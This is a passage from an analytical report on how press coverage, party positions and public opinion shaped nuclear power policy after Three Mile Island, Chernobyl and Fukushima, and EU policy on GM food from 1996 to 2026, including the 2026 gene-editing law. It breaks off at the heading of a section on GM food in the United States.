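On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, so about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the company and federal officials contradicted each other for days, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children living nearby to leave. The accident gave journalists a vivid example of two of Gamson and Modigliani's packages, public accountability and runaway technology. In polls, support for building more plants dropped sharply that April, partly recovered within months, then fell again in the early 1980s.

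The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and in 1980 it adopted many new requirements. Most of them followed directly from what investigators had found. Operators had misunderstood the stuck valve, so plants had to install better instruments, improve their control rooms and train staff more thoroughly. Nobody had been ready to evacuate the area, so each plant needed an emergency plan for the people around it. News coverage may have made the NRC act faster, but the accident explains the content of the rules better than the tone of the coverage does.

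In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland used congressional hearings to study who mobilises after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls these focusing events, meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. Few citizens' groups campaign about hurricanes, so officials and technical experts dominated the debates that followed them. Nuclear power already had organised supporters and opponents, and Three Mile Island mobilised both. Tens of thousands of protesters marched in Washington in May 1979. By the end of the year the industry had set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect plants and raise standards.

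The emergency planning rule also gave opponents a new way to contest plants. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that no evacuation plan for the nearly finished Shoreham plant could work and refused to take part in one. New York State supported the county. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

### Chernobyl in the German and French press

West German coverage had also turned hostile before the accidents. *Framing Fukushima* (Kepplinger and Lemke, 2014) draws on an earlier analysis of seven leading newspapers and weeklies from 1965 to 1986. Coders read 13 issues of each publication per year and rated every favourable or unfavourable statement about nuclear power on a scale from +3 to −3. Coverage was clearly favourable in the late 1960s and unfavourable by 1972. It improved briefly in 1973, when the oil crisis exposed the country's dependence on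 imports, but from 1974 it was almost always negative. The number of statements rose only after the tone had changed. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then increased the volume of coverage further.

This history supports the press-led account better than the American history does. Journalists' own statements turned negative well before politicians' did, and public opinion followed the tone of coverage after about a year. However, the analysis includes only the politicians' statements that newspapers printed, so editors' choices about whom to quote could explain some of the delay. Kepplinger and Lemke also trace the journalists' change of view partly to politics, including the student movement that had influenced many younger reporters.

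They then compare coverage of Chernobyl in three German and three French publications. By their account, fallout in the two countries was similar, except in a small part of Bavaria. In the eight weeks before the accident of 26 April 1986, coders found 458 statements about nuclear power in the German publications and 164 in the French ones. Afterwards they found 17,726 and 6,093, an increase by nearly the same factor in both countries. French newspapers mostly treated Chernobyl as a Soviet problem. Only 15 per cent of the French statements after the accident concerned reactors in France, while 39 per cent of the German statements concerned reactors in West Germany.

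French support for nuclear power still fell by 19 points after Chernobyl, to around 40 per cent by 1990, yet France kept its nuclear programme. The figures come from *A Campaign Effect*, in which Brouard, Gougou and colleagues (2013) combined 302 poll results from 1975 to 2012 into a single index of support. They also coded party programmes from 1958 onwards and found that every major party clearly favoured nuclear power until 1988, except the Socialists in 1981, so voters who had turned against reactors had no major party to switch to.

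Opponents elsewhere had more options. West Germany's Social Democrats, then in opposition, adopted a policy of phasing out nuclear power within ten years in August 1986, and the Greens already had seats in parliament. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990.

### Fukushima in four countries

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Kepplinger and Lemke compared coverage of the accident over the following month in Germany, Switzerland, France and Britain. In each country they analysed two national newspapers, one leaning right and one left, and two television news programmes. The four countries are about equally far from Japan and had similar ties to it, so neither distance nor trade explains the differences in coverage.

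| Coverage in the month after the accident | Germany | Switzerland | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the country's own nuclear power | 291 | 141 | 66 | 20 |
| Statements in favour of an exit | 109 | 85 | 12 | 4 |
| Statements against an exit | 14 | 28 | 18 | 4 |
| Newspaper statements that nuclear risks are large | 58 | 40 | 28 | 31 |
| Newspaper statements that nuclear risks are small | 42 | 19 | 35 | 21 |

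British newspapers were about as negative on the risks as German ones. A tone index based only on statements about risk would be −0.16 for Germany and −0.19 for Britain. German journalists differed mainly in writing far more and repeatedly relating the accident to reactors at home. Coders agreed on only 69 per cent of their judgements about statements, a figure not corrected for chance, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 109 statements in favour of an exit and four is too large to be a coding error. The analysis left out the long special broadcasts on German television, so the true volume of German coverage was probably even higher.

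Memories of earlier accidents seem to have influenced both news coverage and public opinion. *Environmental Debates over Nuclear Energy* (Ho and Kristiansen, 2019) reviews two studies of this. Perko and colleagues examined newspapers in Belgium, Italy, Norway, Russia, Slovenia and Spain over the two months after Fukushima and found that one article in three referred to Chernobyl. Bauer and colleagues analysed public opinion in more than 20 countries between 1996 and 2016. They found that Fukushima alone explained little of the change in opinion, and that countries that had reacted strongly to Chernobyl tended to react strongly again.

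More coverage did not always increase opposition. According to Brouard and colleagues, the French daily *Le Monde* published at most 44 articles a month on nuclear energy between early 2006 and the Fukushima accident. It published 131 in March 2011 and 102 that November, when the Socialists and Greens were arguing over nuclear policy before the presidential election. French support for nuclear power then rose from 50 per cent in October 2011 to 66 per cent in May 2012. Brouard and colleagues attribute the rise to a combination of heavy coverage, open conflict between the parties, and a successful effort by President Nicolas Sarkozy and his allies to reframe the issue. This is hard to reconcile with Mazur's hypothesis that any large amount of coverage increases opposition.

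### Why Germany left

Germany first decided to abandon nuclear power in 2000, when a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on an exit, and passed a law to do so in 2002. As van Hoeve notes in *After the Fukushima Dust Settled*, Angela Merkel's government reversed the plan only half a year before the Fukushima accident. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended that reversal, and the oldest reactors soon shut down. On 27 March the Greens did well enough in Baden-Württemberg's state election to lead a state government for the first time. In June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The loss of Russian gas delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

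Party positions predict these decisions at least as well as coverage does, and they were in place before the coverage. Two German parties had already passed an exit law and were ready to campaign on it. The French and British governments were planning new reactors before the accident and faced no major rival committed to closing the existing ones. The month of hostile coverage is also unlikely to have caused Merkel's first step, the suspension, because German newspapers first carried more than ten items a day on the country's own reactors on 14 March, the day she announced it. Kepplinger and Lemke find that the suspension, which the government probably hoped would calm the debate, gave it new momentum.

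Coverage could have mattered earlier, though, if hostile reporting in the 1970s helped to turn the Social Democrats against nuclear power and build support for the Greens. Coverage may also have made it harder for Merkel to restart the reactors later in 2011. In a survey the year before Fukushima, 85 per cent of German journalists opposed longer operating lives for the plants, while the public was almost evenly divided on nuclear power. Four countries are too few to separate the effects of coverage from those of party politics, especially when hostile coverage and hostile parties occur together. In a summary of the research, the European Journalism Observatory doubts that historians will ever know clearly whether Merkel or the journalists changed German policy.

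Japan is an exception. Its media at first concentrated on the earthquake and tsunami and largely followed the official line on radiation, according to Meissner, while German outlets focused on the nuclear plant from the start. Japan had still shut down all its reactors by May 2012. Direct experience of disaster, and the safety reviews that followed, could change policy without alarmist coverage.

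### The American party gap

In the United States, support for nuclear power has risen and fallen, but the gap between the parties has not widened much. In a March 2025 poll, 61 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, just below the record of 62 per cent in 2010, the year before Fukushima. In 2016, five years after the accident, a majority opposed it for the only time since Gallup began asking in 1994. Gallup links that low point to low petrol prices, which gave people little reason to want other sources of energy.

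The size of the party gap on nuclear power depends on the survey question. For *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), Pew Research Center asked about building more plants. For *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), Pew and Gallup, respectively, asked what the country or its government should promote.

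| Poll | Position | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2020 | Favour more nuclear plants | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| Pew 2025 | Favour more nuclear plants | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Gallup 2025 | Favour the use of nuclear energy | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| Pew 2022 | Government should encourage it | 42% | 32% | 10 |
| Pew 2026 | Government should encourage it | 54% | 38% | 16 |
| Gallup 2026 | Country should put more emphasis on it | 52% | 42% | 10 |

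Gallup's 28-point gap is partly a result of counting independents separately, whereas the other polls grouped those who lean towards a party with its supporters. Pew's 17-point gap in 2025 is in line with the long-standing one that Lovering and Hobbs Baker describe.

Republican support for renewable energy, by contrast, fell over the same years. In 2020, 65 per cent of Republicans told Pew that the country should give renewable energy priority over fossil fuels, but only 28 per cent did in 2026. President Trump opposed many of the subsidies for wind and solar power that President Biden had supported, but both men supported nuclear power. Gallup observed in 2023 that leaders of both parties favoured it even though their voters still differed. The leaders' agreement did not close the gap between their voters, but it may have kept voters from dividing by party as sharply as they did over wind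 and solar.

### Why support returned

Climate change gave people who cared about the environment a reason to reconsider nuclear power. When Pew Research Center asked supporters of new plants for their main reason, 40 per cent said nuclear power was clean or low-carbon, and only 13 per cent mentioned safety. Among opponents, 44 per cent cited safety concerns. Many supporters may have decided that the benefits outweighed the risk without concluding that the risk was small.

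Energy prices and security probably helped public support recover too. Prices rose after 2021, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the supply of gas a security problem. Gallup suggests that high inflation may have contributed. Pew conducted its 2026 survey a few weeks into an American military conflict with Iran that had raised petrol prices.

Technology companies have recently begun to look for large amounts of steady electricity for AI data centres. In *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, Walton (2026) reports that Google and Amazon signed 20-year contracts within about a week of each other, supporting almost 1.1 gigawatts of extra nuclear capacity. Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) suggests that data centres may also have raised public support by pushing up electricity prices. This can explain only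 part of the change, because Democrats' support on Pew's question about government encouragement rose between 2022 and 2023, before AI's electricity needs had become a major public issue. The companies' contracts do more to explain why plant owners had money to expand than why public support rose.

Support is also weaker for plants nearby. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 53 per cent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own area and 45 per cent favoured one. None of these polls recorded which news coverage respondents had seen, so they cannot show whether friendlier coverage contributed to the recovery in support.

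### Rewriting the American rules

Both parties supported expanding nuclear power when Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, and President Biden signed it in July. The act lowered licensing fees for advanced reactors and required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. Critics worried that this weakened the separation between safety regulation and promotion that Congress had established in 1974.

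On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC responded with a 553-page proposal. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposed changes cover existing plants as well as new applicants.

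The first major reactor rule under the order became final on 22 October 2026, less than seven months after the NRC proposed it. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that companies may now support a licence application with test data from government demonstration reactors. They must still meet the NRC's safety requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own. In November the NRC also limited the work of its independent safety committee to new designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee remains because the Atomic Energy Act requires it, and only Congress can remove that requirement.

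The planned restart of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shows how the old and new rules now work together. The reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its owner, Constellation, plans to reopen it in 2027 as the Crane Clean Energy Center to supply power for Microsoft. Owners are also bringing back two other closed American plants, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Larson's *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (2026) treats the three restarts as evidence that regulators can move quickly. But Constellation still needed an environmental review, a duty the Calvert Cliffs court enforced in 1971. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that officials found no significant impact. Emergency planning is also still required, and it was a subject of the July public meeting covered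 in The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026).

### How long the restrictions lasted

Many restrictions on nuclear power survived for decades after press attention had faded.

| Restriction | Adopted | Later history | Years before repeal or relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's limit on new plants | 1976 | Still in force in 2025 | None by 2025 |
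| Sweden's planned phase-out | 1980 | Parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010 | 30 |
| US emergency planning rule | 1980 | Alternative for small reactors added in 2023 | 43 |
| Wisconsin's limit on new plants | 1983 | Repealed in 2016 | 33 |
| Illinois's ban on new plants | 1987 | Opened to small reactors in 2023 | 36 |
| Germany's exit law | 2002 | Weakened in 2010, restored in 2011, completed in 2023 | 8, then reinstated |
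| Belgium's exit law | 2003 | Repealed in 2025 | 22 |
| France's plan to cut nuclear power to half of its electricity | 2015 | Abandoned in 2023 | 8 |

For most of the time the American state bans were in force, hardly any company wanted to build a reactor, so the bans had little effect and few people had a reason to campaign for repeal. Their long life therefore does not prove that they remained popular. Once utilities and governments wanted new plants, both a Republican legislature in Wisconsin and a Democratic one in Illinois relaxed their rules. The French target met resistance much sooner because it would have required the country to replace a large share of its working generating capacity.

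Cross-party support also helped policies last. Merkel's 2010 extension, which the opposition had promised to reverse, lasted about six months. Government and opposition parties both voted for the 2011 exit, which survived three changes of coalition and an energy crisis. By the time support for nuclear power recovered in Germany, owners had begun dismantling the reactors, so a new law alone could not restart them.

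## GM food in Europe, 1996 to 2026

The European Union (EU) approved its first genetically modified (GM) food crops in 1996 and had in effect stopped approving them by 1999. Nothing like Chernobyl happened in between, and no approved product had made anyone ill, as far as scientists knew. In February 1999 several British newspapers campaigned against GM food, and that June ministers from across the EU announced the halt. This sequence is weaker evidence that the press changed policy than it appears, because approvals had stalled before the British campaigns began, and Britain was one of only three member states that joined neither of the declarations behind the halt.

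### Soya, maize and a cloned sheep

From 1973 until 1996, British news coverage of biotechnology was mostly positive and public support was fairly strong, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for Parliament's science office. Shops sold cheese made with an enzyme from GM yeast, and two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995–96. Some campaign groups objected, but customers bought both.

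In March 1996 the British health minister, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. They had most likely caught it from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. For years ministers had assured the public that British beef was safe. That autumn the first American soya harvest to include GM beans arrived in Europe. Monsanto had engineered the beans to survive its weedkiller Roundup, and exporters had mixed them with ordinary ones. Food companies put soya in many processed foods. Shoppers could avoid GM tomato paste, which was labelled, but they had no practical way to avoid the soya.

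The EU's approval procedure caused further trouble. Under a 1990 directive, a company applied to one national government, which assessed the product. If other governments objected, all the governments voted, and if ministers could not agree, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided alone. In December 1996 the Commission backed an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis, despite opposition from Austria, Britain, Denmark and Sweden. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy responded with national bans (Tiberghien and Papic, *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*, 2006). In April 1997 EU scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but the other governments would not force the two countries to lift them.

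In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, recalls that one British headline celebrated a world first, but within a day newspapers were writing about "Hitler's dream", and by the third day about eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell suspects that such images stay with people and influence how they think about the technology. If so, they affected views of some uses more than others. Among Europeans with a settled view, opposition to GM medicines rose only from 9 to 13 per cent between 1996 and 1999, while opposition to GM food rose much more.

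In *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology*, Bauer and Gaskell treat the arrival of GM soya in Europe and the cloning of Dolly the sheep as a turning point, but they argue that both events mattered because concern had been building since the early 1970s. Teams from 14 countries each compiled a chronology of their government's policies from 1973 to 1996 and analysed newspapers that politicians and other journalists read closely. Surveys in the autumn of 1996 measured public opinion. Researchers can therefore compare the timing of coverage and policy across countries, though the one or two newspapers analysed in each country may not represent its press well. The newspaper analysis also ends in 1996, just as the main dispute was beginning.

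Governments argued most about labelling. A 1997 EU law required labels on new GM foods but exempted the GM soya and maize the EU had already approved, the products most likely to reach shoppers. In Britain, opposition grew during 1998. The frozen-food chain Iceland announced in April that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. The Prince of Wales called for a public debate in June. In July English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, asked for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting, and in August the House of Commons banned GM food from its own restaurants.

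The EU approved no new GM organism for more than five years after October 1998, when it had a backlog of about 11 applications. On 22 December 1998, environment ministers agreed to start applying stricter risk assessments without waiting for a new law, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. European policy was already becoming more restrictive when the British press campaigns began in February 1999.

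### The Pusztai affair and the press campaigns

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not published the experiments, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* printed a letter, organised by an environmental group, in which about 20 scientists supported his work. Without the letter, the dispute might have stayed among scientists. In May the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion.

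GM food had entered party politics before the letter appeared. At the start of February the Conservative leader, William Hague, called for a moratorium on GM food and crops, and Tony Blair's Labour government refused. Durant and Lindsey consider this break in a long-standing consensus "a crucially important new element". The *Daily Mail* launched an official campaign on 6 February, and the next day the *Independent on Sunday*'s front page declared the crops "out of control". After the letter, GM food was the main story in most news outlets for more than a week. Greenpeace tipped four tonnes of soya outside the prime minister's house. The *Daily Mirror* called Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying that he ate GM food and thought it safe. The *Guardian* wrongly linked Pusztai's potatoes to a gene patent controlled by the science minister, Lord Sainsbury.

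Durant and Lindsey collected 1,854 articles about biotechnology from 11 national newspapers between 8 January and 8 June 1999. Coders recorded the type and subject of each article, and their coding was 94 per cent reliable in a check on 5 per cent of the sample. Durant and Lindsey classed eight of the newspapers as campaigning because they had either announced a campaign or written in a campaigning style. The other three were *The Times*, the *Sunday Times* and the *Daily Telegraph*.

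| Share of each group's biotechnology articles | Campaigning papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| News about GM food | 25% | 33% |
| Features about GM food | 10% | 8% |
| Commentary about GM food | 27% | 22% |
| Articles on another subject that mention GM food | 23% | 12% |
| Articles on other biotechnology | 15% | 26% |

The gap in commentary between the campaigning newspapers and the others was widest before the dispute became front-page news. In January, about a third of the campaigning newspapers' articles on GM food were commentary, while the other papers published none. Durant and Lindsey conclude that the campaigning newspapers helped to drive the debate and the others followed. The early commentary supports this, but other parts of the comparison are circular. Durant and Lindsey identified campaigning papers partly by their sensational headlines and emotive language, so these papers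 would be expected to print more of both. Nearly half of all commentary was also readers' letters, so it partly reflected readers' own feelings, even though editors chose which letters to print.

The study is also limited as evidence on tone, because Durant and Lindsey did not have time to code whether articles were favourable and instead described tone from their own reading. They rank the *Express* with the *Mail* as the fiercest campaigners, yet the *Express* was not among the 11 newspapers in the study. Their figures on authorship are more informative. Political journalists wrote about a third of the news articles and science correspondents about a tenth, so most scientists who complained that the press had misreported the science were complaining about reporters covering a political row.

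It is hard to say whether politicians or newspapers acted first. Hague spoke out a few days before the *Mail* announced its campaign, which fits the indexing theory that journalists follow splits among political leaders. But the *Mail* had been hostile to GM food for months, and it was competing with the *Express* for readers. Durant and Lindsey think editors had noticed that government policy no longer matched public opinion, and that press coverage and public opinion then strengthened each other. They also doubt that any editor would have campaigned without expecting readers to agree.

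British voters had little reason to divide by party over GM food, because those of almost any political persuasion could hear criticism of it from a prominent source they trusted. The critics included the Conservative leader, Labour backbenchers, the heir to the throne, the right-leaning *Mail* and the left-leaning *Guardian*.

Supermarkets acted before the law changed. In mid-March the major chains retreated from GM ingredients, even though the soya was still legal and the government still considered it safe. Gaskell attributes this mainly to competition, since no chain wanted to be the last to sell GM food after the supermarket Iceland had used its removal as a selling point. The withdrawals then increased public suspicion. People in Gaskell's focus groups said, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

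*The Media and Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) provides better evidence that news coverage affected opinion. It uses data on British attitudes from before, during and after the heavy coverage of spring 1999. People saw GM food as riskier while coverage was heavy, and this perception weakened when coverage declined, as the social amplification framework predicts. Perceived benefits fell and did not recover, while trust in the regulators did not change. Supermarkets withdrew GM products during the same months, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the coverage from that of the withdrawals.

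The British government tightened its rules on releasing GM crops and reviewed the membership and remit of its advisory committee on such releases. But Blair did not give way on the main demand. He warned in the *Daily Telegraph* that a ban would endanger the country's biotechnology industry, and in May his office accused the BBC of failing to take a measured view.

### The June 1999 Council

Environment ministers from the EU's 15 member states met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted full rules on labelling and traceability (records that follow a GM product from seed to shop). Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach", with no product approved until it was shown not to harm health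 or the environment. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces both declarations. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters "It will be a de facto moratorium", although ministers could not legally call it one (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999).

Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither text. The British environment minister, Michael Meacher, told Parliament that the government had not supported a suspension and doubted its legal basis (Hansard, 1999). Britain had the loudest press campaign but refused to join the suspension that people often credit to that campaign. British newspapers might still have influenced ministers elsewhere, but France, Austria and Denmark had their own disputes about GM crops, which the British press had not started.

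The voting rules explain why five countries were enough. In 1999 a proposal needed 62 of the 87 votes in the Council, where ministers from the national governments meet, so any group with 26 votes could prevent a majority. The votes of the five were:

France 10 + Italy 10 + Greece 5 + Denmark 3 + Luxembourg 2 = 30

This did not give them a legal veto, because the Commission could still approve a product on its own, as it had done with the maize. But three governments had responded to that decision with bans, and another unpopular approval could have led to more, so the Commission left the applications pending.

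In their declarations, the five wanted to "restore public and market confidence" and the seven cited "increasing public concern", so ministers at least presented the halt as a response to the public. Some may also have had less principled reasons. France, Italy and Ireland abstained when the others agreed on a revised directive at the same meeting, although the Commission was then reviewing applications that had come through those three countries. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* reports that this irritated the Commission. The revised directive limited approvals to ten years and allowed authorities to consider ethics as well as science, according to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*.

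### Opinion in fifteen countries

Interviewers for the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked people in 1996 and again in 1999 whether using biotechnology in food production was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Gaskell counts people as opponents if they called it risky and answered no to the other three questions. Supporters called it useful, acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they also called it risky. On this measure, opposition to GM food across the EU rose from 39 per cent in 1996 to 53 per cent in 1999.

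These percentages leave out about half the sample, who skipped a question or gave a less common combination of answers. Among all respondents, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 per cent. Many of those who stopped supporting GM food did not become firm opponents.

The table compares opposition in 1999 with each government's position that June. The last column ranks the countries by their support in 1996 for biotechnology in general, including its medical uses, with 1 as the least supportive.

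| Country | Opponents of GM food, 1999 | Position in June 1999 | Rank in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 81% | Suspend approvals | 11 |
| Austria | 70% | Precautionary approach | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 70% | Suspend approvals | 5 |
| Denmark | 65% | Suspend approvals | 4 |
| France | 65% | Suspend approvals | 9 |
| Sweden | 59% | Precautionary approach | 3 |
| Belgium | 53% | Precautionary approach | 10 |
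| United Kingdom | 53% | Neither | 8 |
| Germany | 51% | Precautionary approach | 2 |
| Italy | 51% | Suspend approvals | 12 |
| Portugal | 45% | Neither | 15 |
| Ireland | 44% | Neither | 6 |
| Finland | 31% | Precautionary approach | 13 |
| Spain | 30% | Precautionary approach | 14 |
| Netherlands | 25% | Precautionary approach | 7 |

Opposition averaged 66 per cent in the five countries that wanted to suspend approvals, 46 per cent in the seven that promised precaution and 47 per cent in the three that signed neither text. So governments with more hostile publics tended to take the hardest line. But *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Allum, Bauer and colleagues, dates the interviews to November 1999, five months after the Council met, so some people may have become more suspicious because their government had called for a halt. And the Dutch and Spanish governments signed the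 precautionary text even though most of their citizens with a settled view supported GM food.

Even after the press campaigns, British opposition to GM food matched the EU average. In the general ranking, Britain moved only from eighth to seventh least supportive. That ranking covers medicine as well as food, so it could hide a larger shift on food, but it doesn't suggest that Britain became an outlier. Greece moved from eleventh to first. Gaskell suggests that this may be due to an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts of GM foods, among other things.

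### Food scares, Green parties and farmers

Ansell and Vogel, whose work Tiberghien and Papic review, put more weight on distrust than on the press. They describe European food safety as a case of "contested governance", in which people dispute not only particular decisions but also who should make them and on what basis. In their account, BSE triggered this dispute. British journalists did connect GM food with BSE. A quarter of the articles on GM food in January 1999 also mentioned BSE or a related term, although the share over the whole five months was 13 per cent.

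BSE explains opposition in the rest of Europe less well. Tiberghien and Papic point out that movements against GM crops in Denmark, Austria and Germany began before the BSE crisis, and that trust in beef later recovered while distrust of GM food remained. Also, the 1996 Eurobarometer interviews took place in October and November, more than six months after Dorrell's announcement, so the 1996 figures already included the first shock of BSE. Something else must have contributed to the increase by 1999.

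Protectionism is another common explanation, especially in the United States, but the halt was a poor way to help European farmers. It cut American sales, and between 1995 and 2004 the American share of the EU's maize imports, counting trade between member states, fell from 32 to 1 per cent. European growers' share rose only from 62 to 68 per cent, however, while Argentina and Brazil together gained 20 points. Most large farming organisations also supported GM crops, because they feared falling behind foreign competitors. The farmers who campaigned against the crops, such as those in France's Confédération Paysanne, mostly ran small farms. Germany, Britain and France each had hundreds of biotechnology companies, which also lost the argument.

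Meins and Bernauer explain how such companies could lose. In most regulation, a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each have little to gain. Meins argues that public outrage weakens this advantage by helping consumer and environmental groups recruit and raise money. People are more easily outraged by a risk that is involuntary, unfamiliar and hard to see, and unlabelled soya fits that description. Intensive media coverage can make such a risk more vivid, so the press has a secondary role in Meins's account.

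Bernauer adds that the EU gave campaigners more places to press their case than a single national government would have, and they needed to persuade only some of the 15 governments. Once a few countries had banned a product, the others had to choose between stricter common rules and the break-up of the common market. This gave countries such as Austria and Luxembourg influence far out of proportion to their populations, and it does not depend on press coverage in other countries.

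Green parties helped bring about calls for a suspension in some countries, but governments without them made the same demand. In June 1999 Greens held the environment ministry in France, Germany, Italy and Finland. Two of those governments called for a suspension and two signed the milder text. The other three countries that demanded a suspension, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, had no Greens in government. France was among the governments most favourable to GM food until 1998 and led the opposition a year later. That change was too quick for any deep national attitude to food to explain it.

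### From moratorium to permanent rules

The halt lasted about five years, but the laws that ended it have lasted much longer. A 2001 directive wrote the precautionary principle into the approval process, and two 2003 regulations require companies to trace GM products through the supply chain and label any food with more than 0.9 per cent GM content. Foods such as refined oil need a label even when processing has removed all the modified DNA, because the rule depends on the production method.

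Approvals resumed in 2004, but the votes hardly changed. By mid-2006 the EU had approved nine more products, and in no case had enough governments voted for or against to settle the matter, so the Commission had to decide each time. Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands began to vote in favour, which suggests that labelling had been their real concern. Most of the countries that joined the EU in 2004 voted against.

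The United States, Canada and Argentina filed a complaint against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay and so broke the EU's trade commitments. The panel did not judge whether GM food was safe. The moratorium had already ended, so the ruling changed little, and it did not affect the labelling rules. National bans were harder to remove. In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to lift several of them, and the ministers refused (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Environment Council*, 2005).

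Public support continued to fall after the press lost interest. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reports in *Eurobarometer* (2010) that support trended downward from 1996 to 2010, when only 5 per cent of Europeans strongly supported GM food. Support had dropped sharply even in Spain, where farmers grew GM maize. This fits part of what Frewer, Miles and Marsh found. Fear may fade as coverage declines, but people who see no benefit in a product have no reason to start supporting it. European shoppers had little chance to discover a benefit, since supermarkets stocked hardly any GM food. European farmers planted about 95,000 hectares of GM crops in 2009, out of 134 million worldwide.

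The EU eventually made the national bans legal. The Commission proposed this in 2010, and the Council of the EU's *Council reaches political agreement on new rules for growing GMOs* (2014) lists land use and socioeconomic reasons among the grounds that ministers accepted. Under the directive that followed in 2015, a government can forbid farmers to grow a crop that the EU has approved without claiming that it is dangerous. More than half of the member states soon did so. The directive covers only cultivation, so European livestock farmers could go on importing GM soya for feed. The compromise lasted partly because countries that disliked GM crops could keep them out of their fields without cutting off feed supplies.

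### Gene-edited plants

The first major relaxation came in 2026 and applies to plants made with new genomic techniques. These techniques, such as gene editing, can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2018 that such plants fell under the 2001 directive. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council agreed on a separate law for them in December 2025, and the Parliament adopted it on 17 June 2026.

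The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories of plants. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes, of a type that ordinary breeding could also have produced, and the law treats them like conventional plants once officials have confirmed this. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the older GM rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a reprint of the Parliament's announcement, adds that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, an exclusion the Parliament had requested. The soya and maize that began the dispute in 1996 had these traits, so the law leaves the restrictions on that generation of crops in place.

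The law's supporters promised crops that would resist drought and disease and need fewer pesticides, and argued that Europe would depend less on imports. The public had not seen these benefits in weedkiller-resistant soya. Farmers' and food companies' organisations, divided or cautious in 1999, were now united. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 of them welcomed the vote.

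Some of the coverage was hostile. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused lawmakers in its headline of abolishing "minimum rights for consumers, breeders, food sector", and described the vote as a failure to protect farmers and consumers. One headline is not enough to judge the tone of the press in 27 countries, but opponents were still calling the plants GMOs, while the Parliament's announcement presented them as tools for sustainable farming.

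The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal and applies two years after that. As of December 2026, gene-edited plants in both categories still fall under the older GM rules, and will until at least July 2028.

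## GM food in the United States, 1992 to 2026

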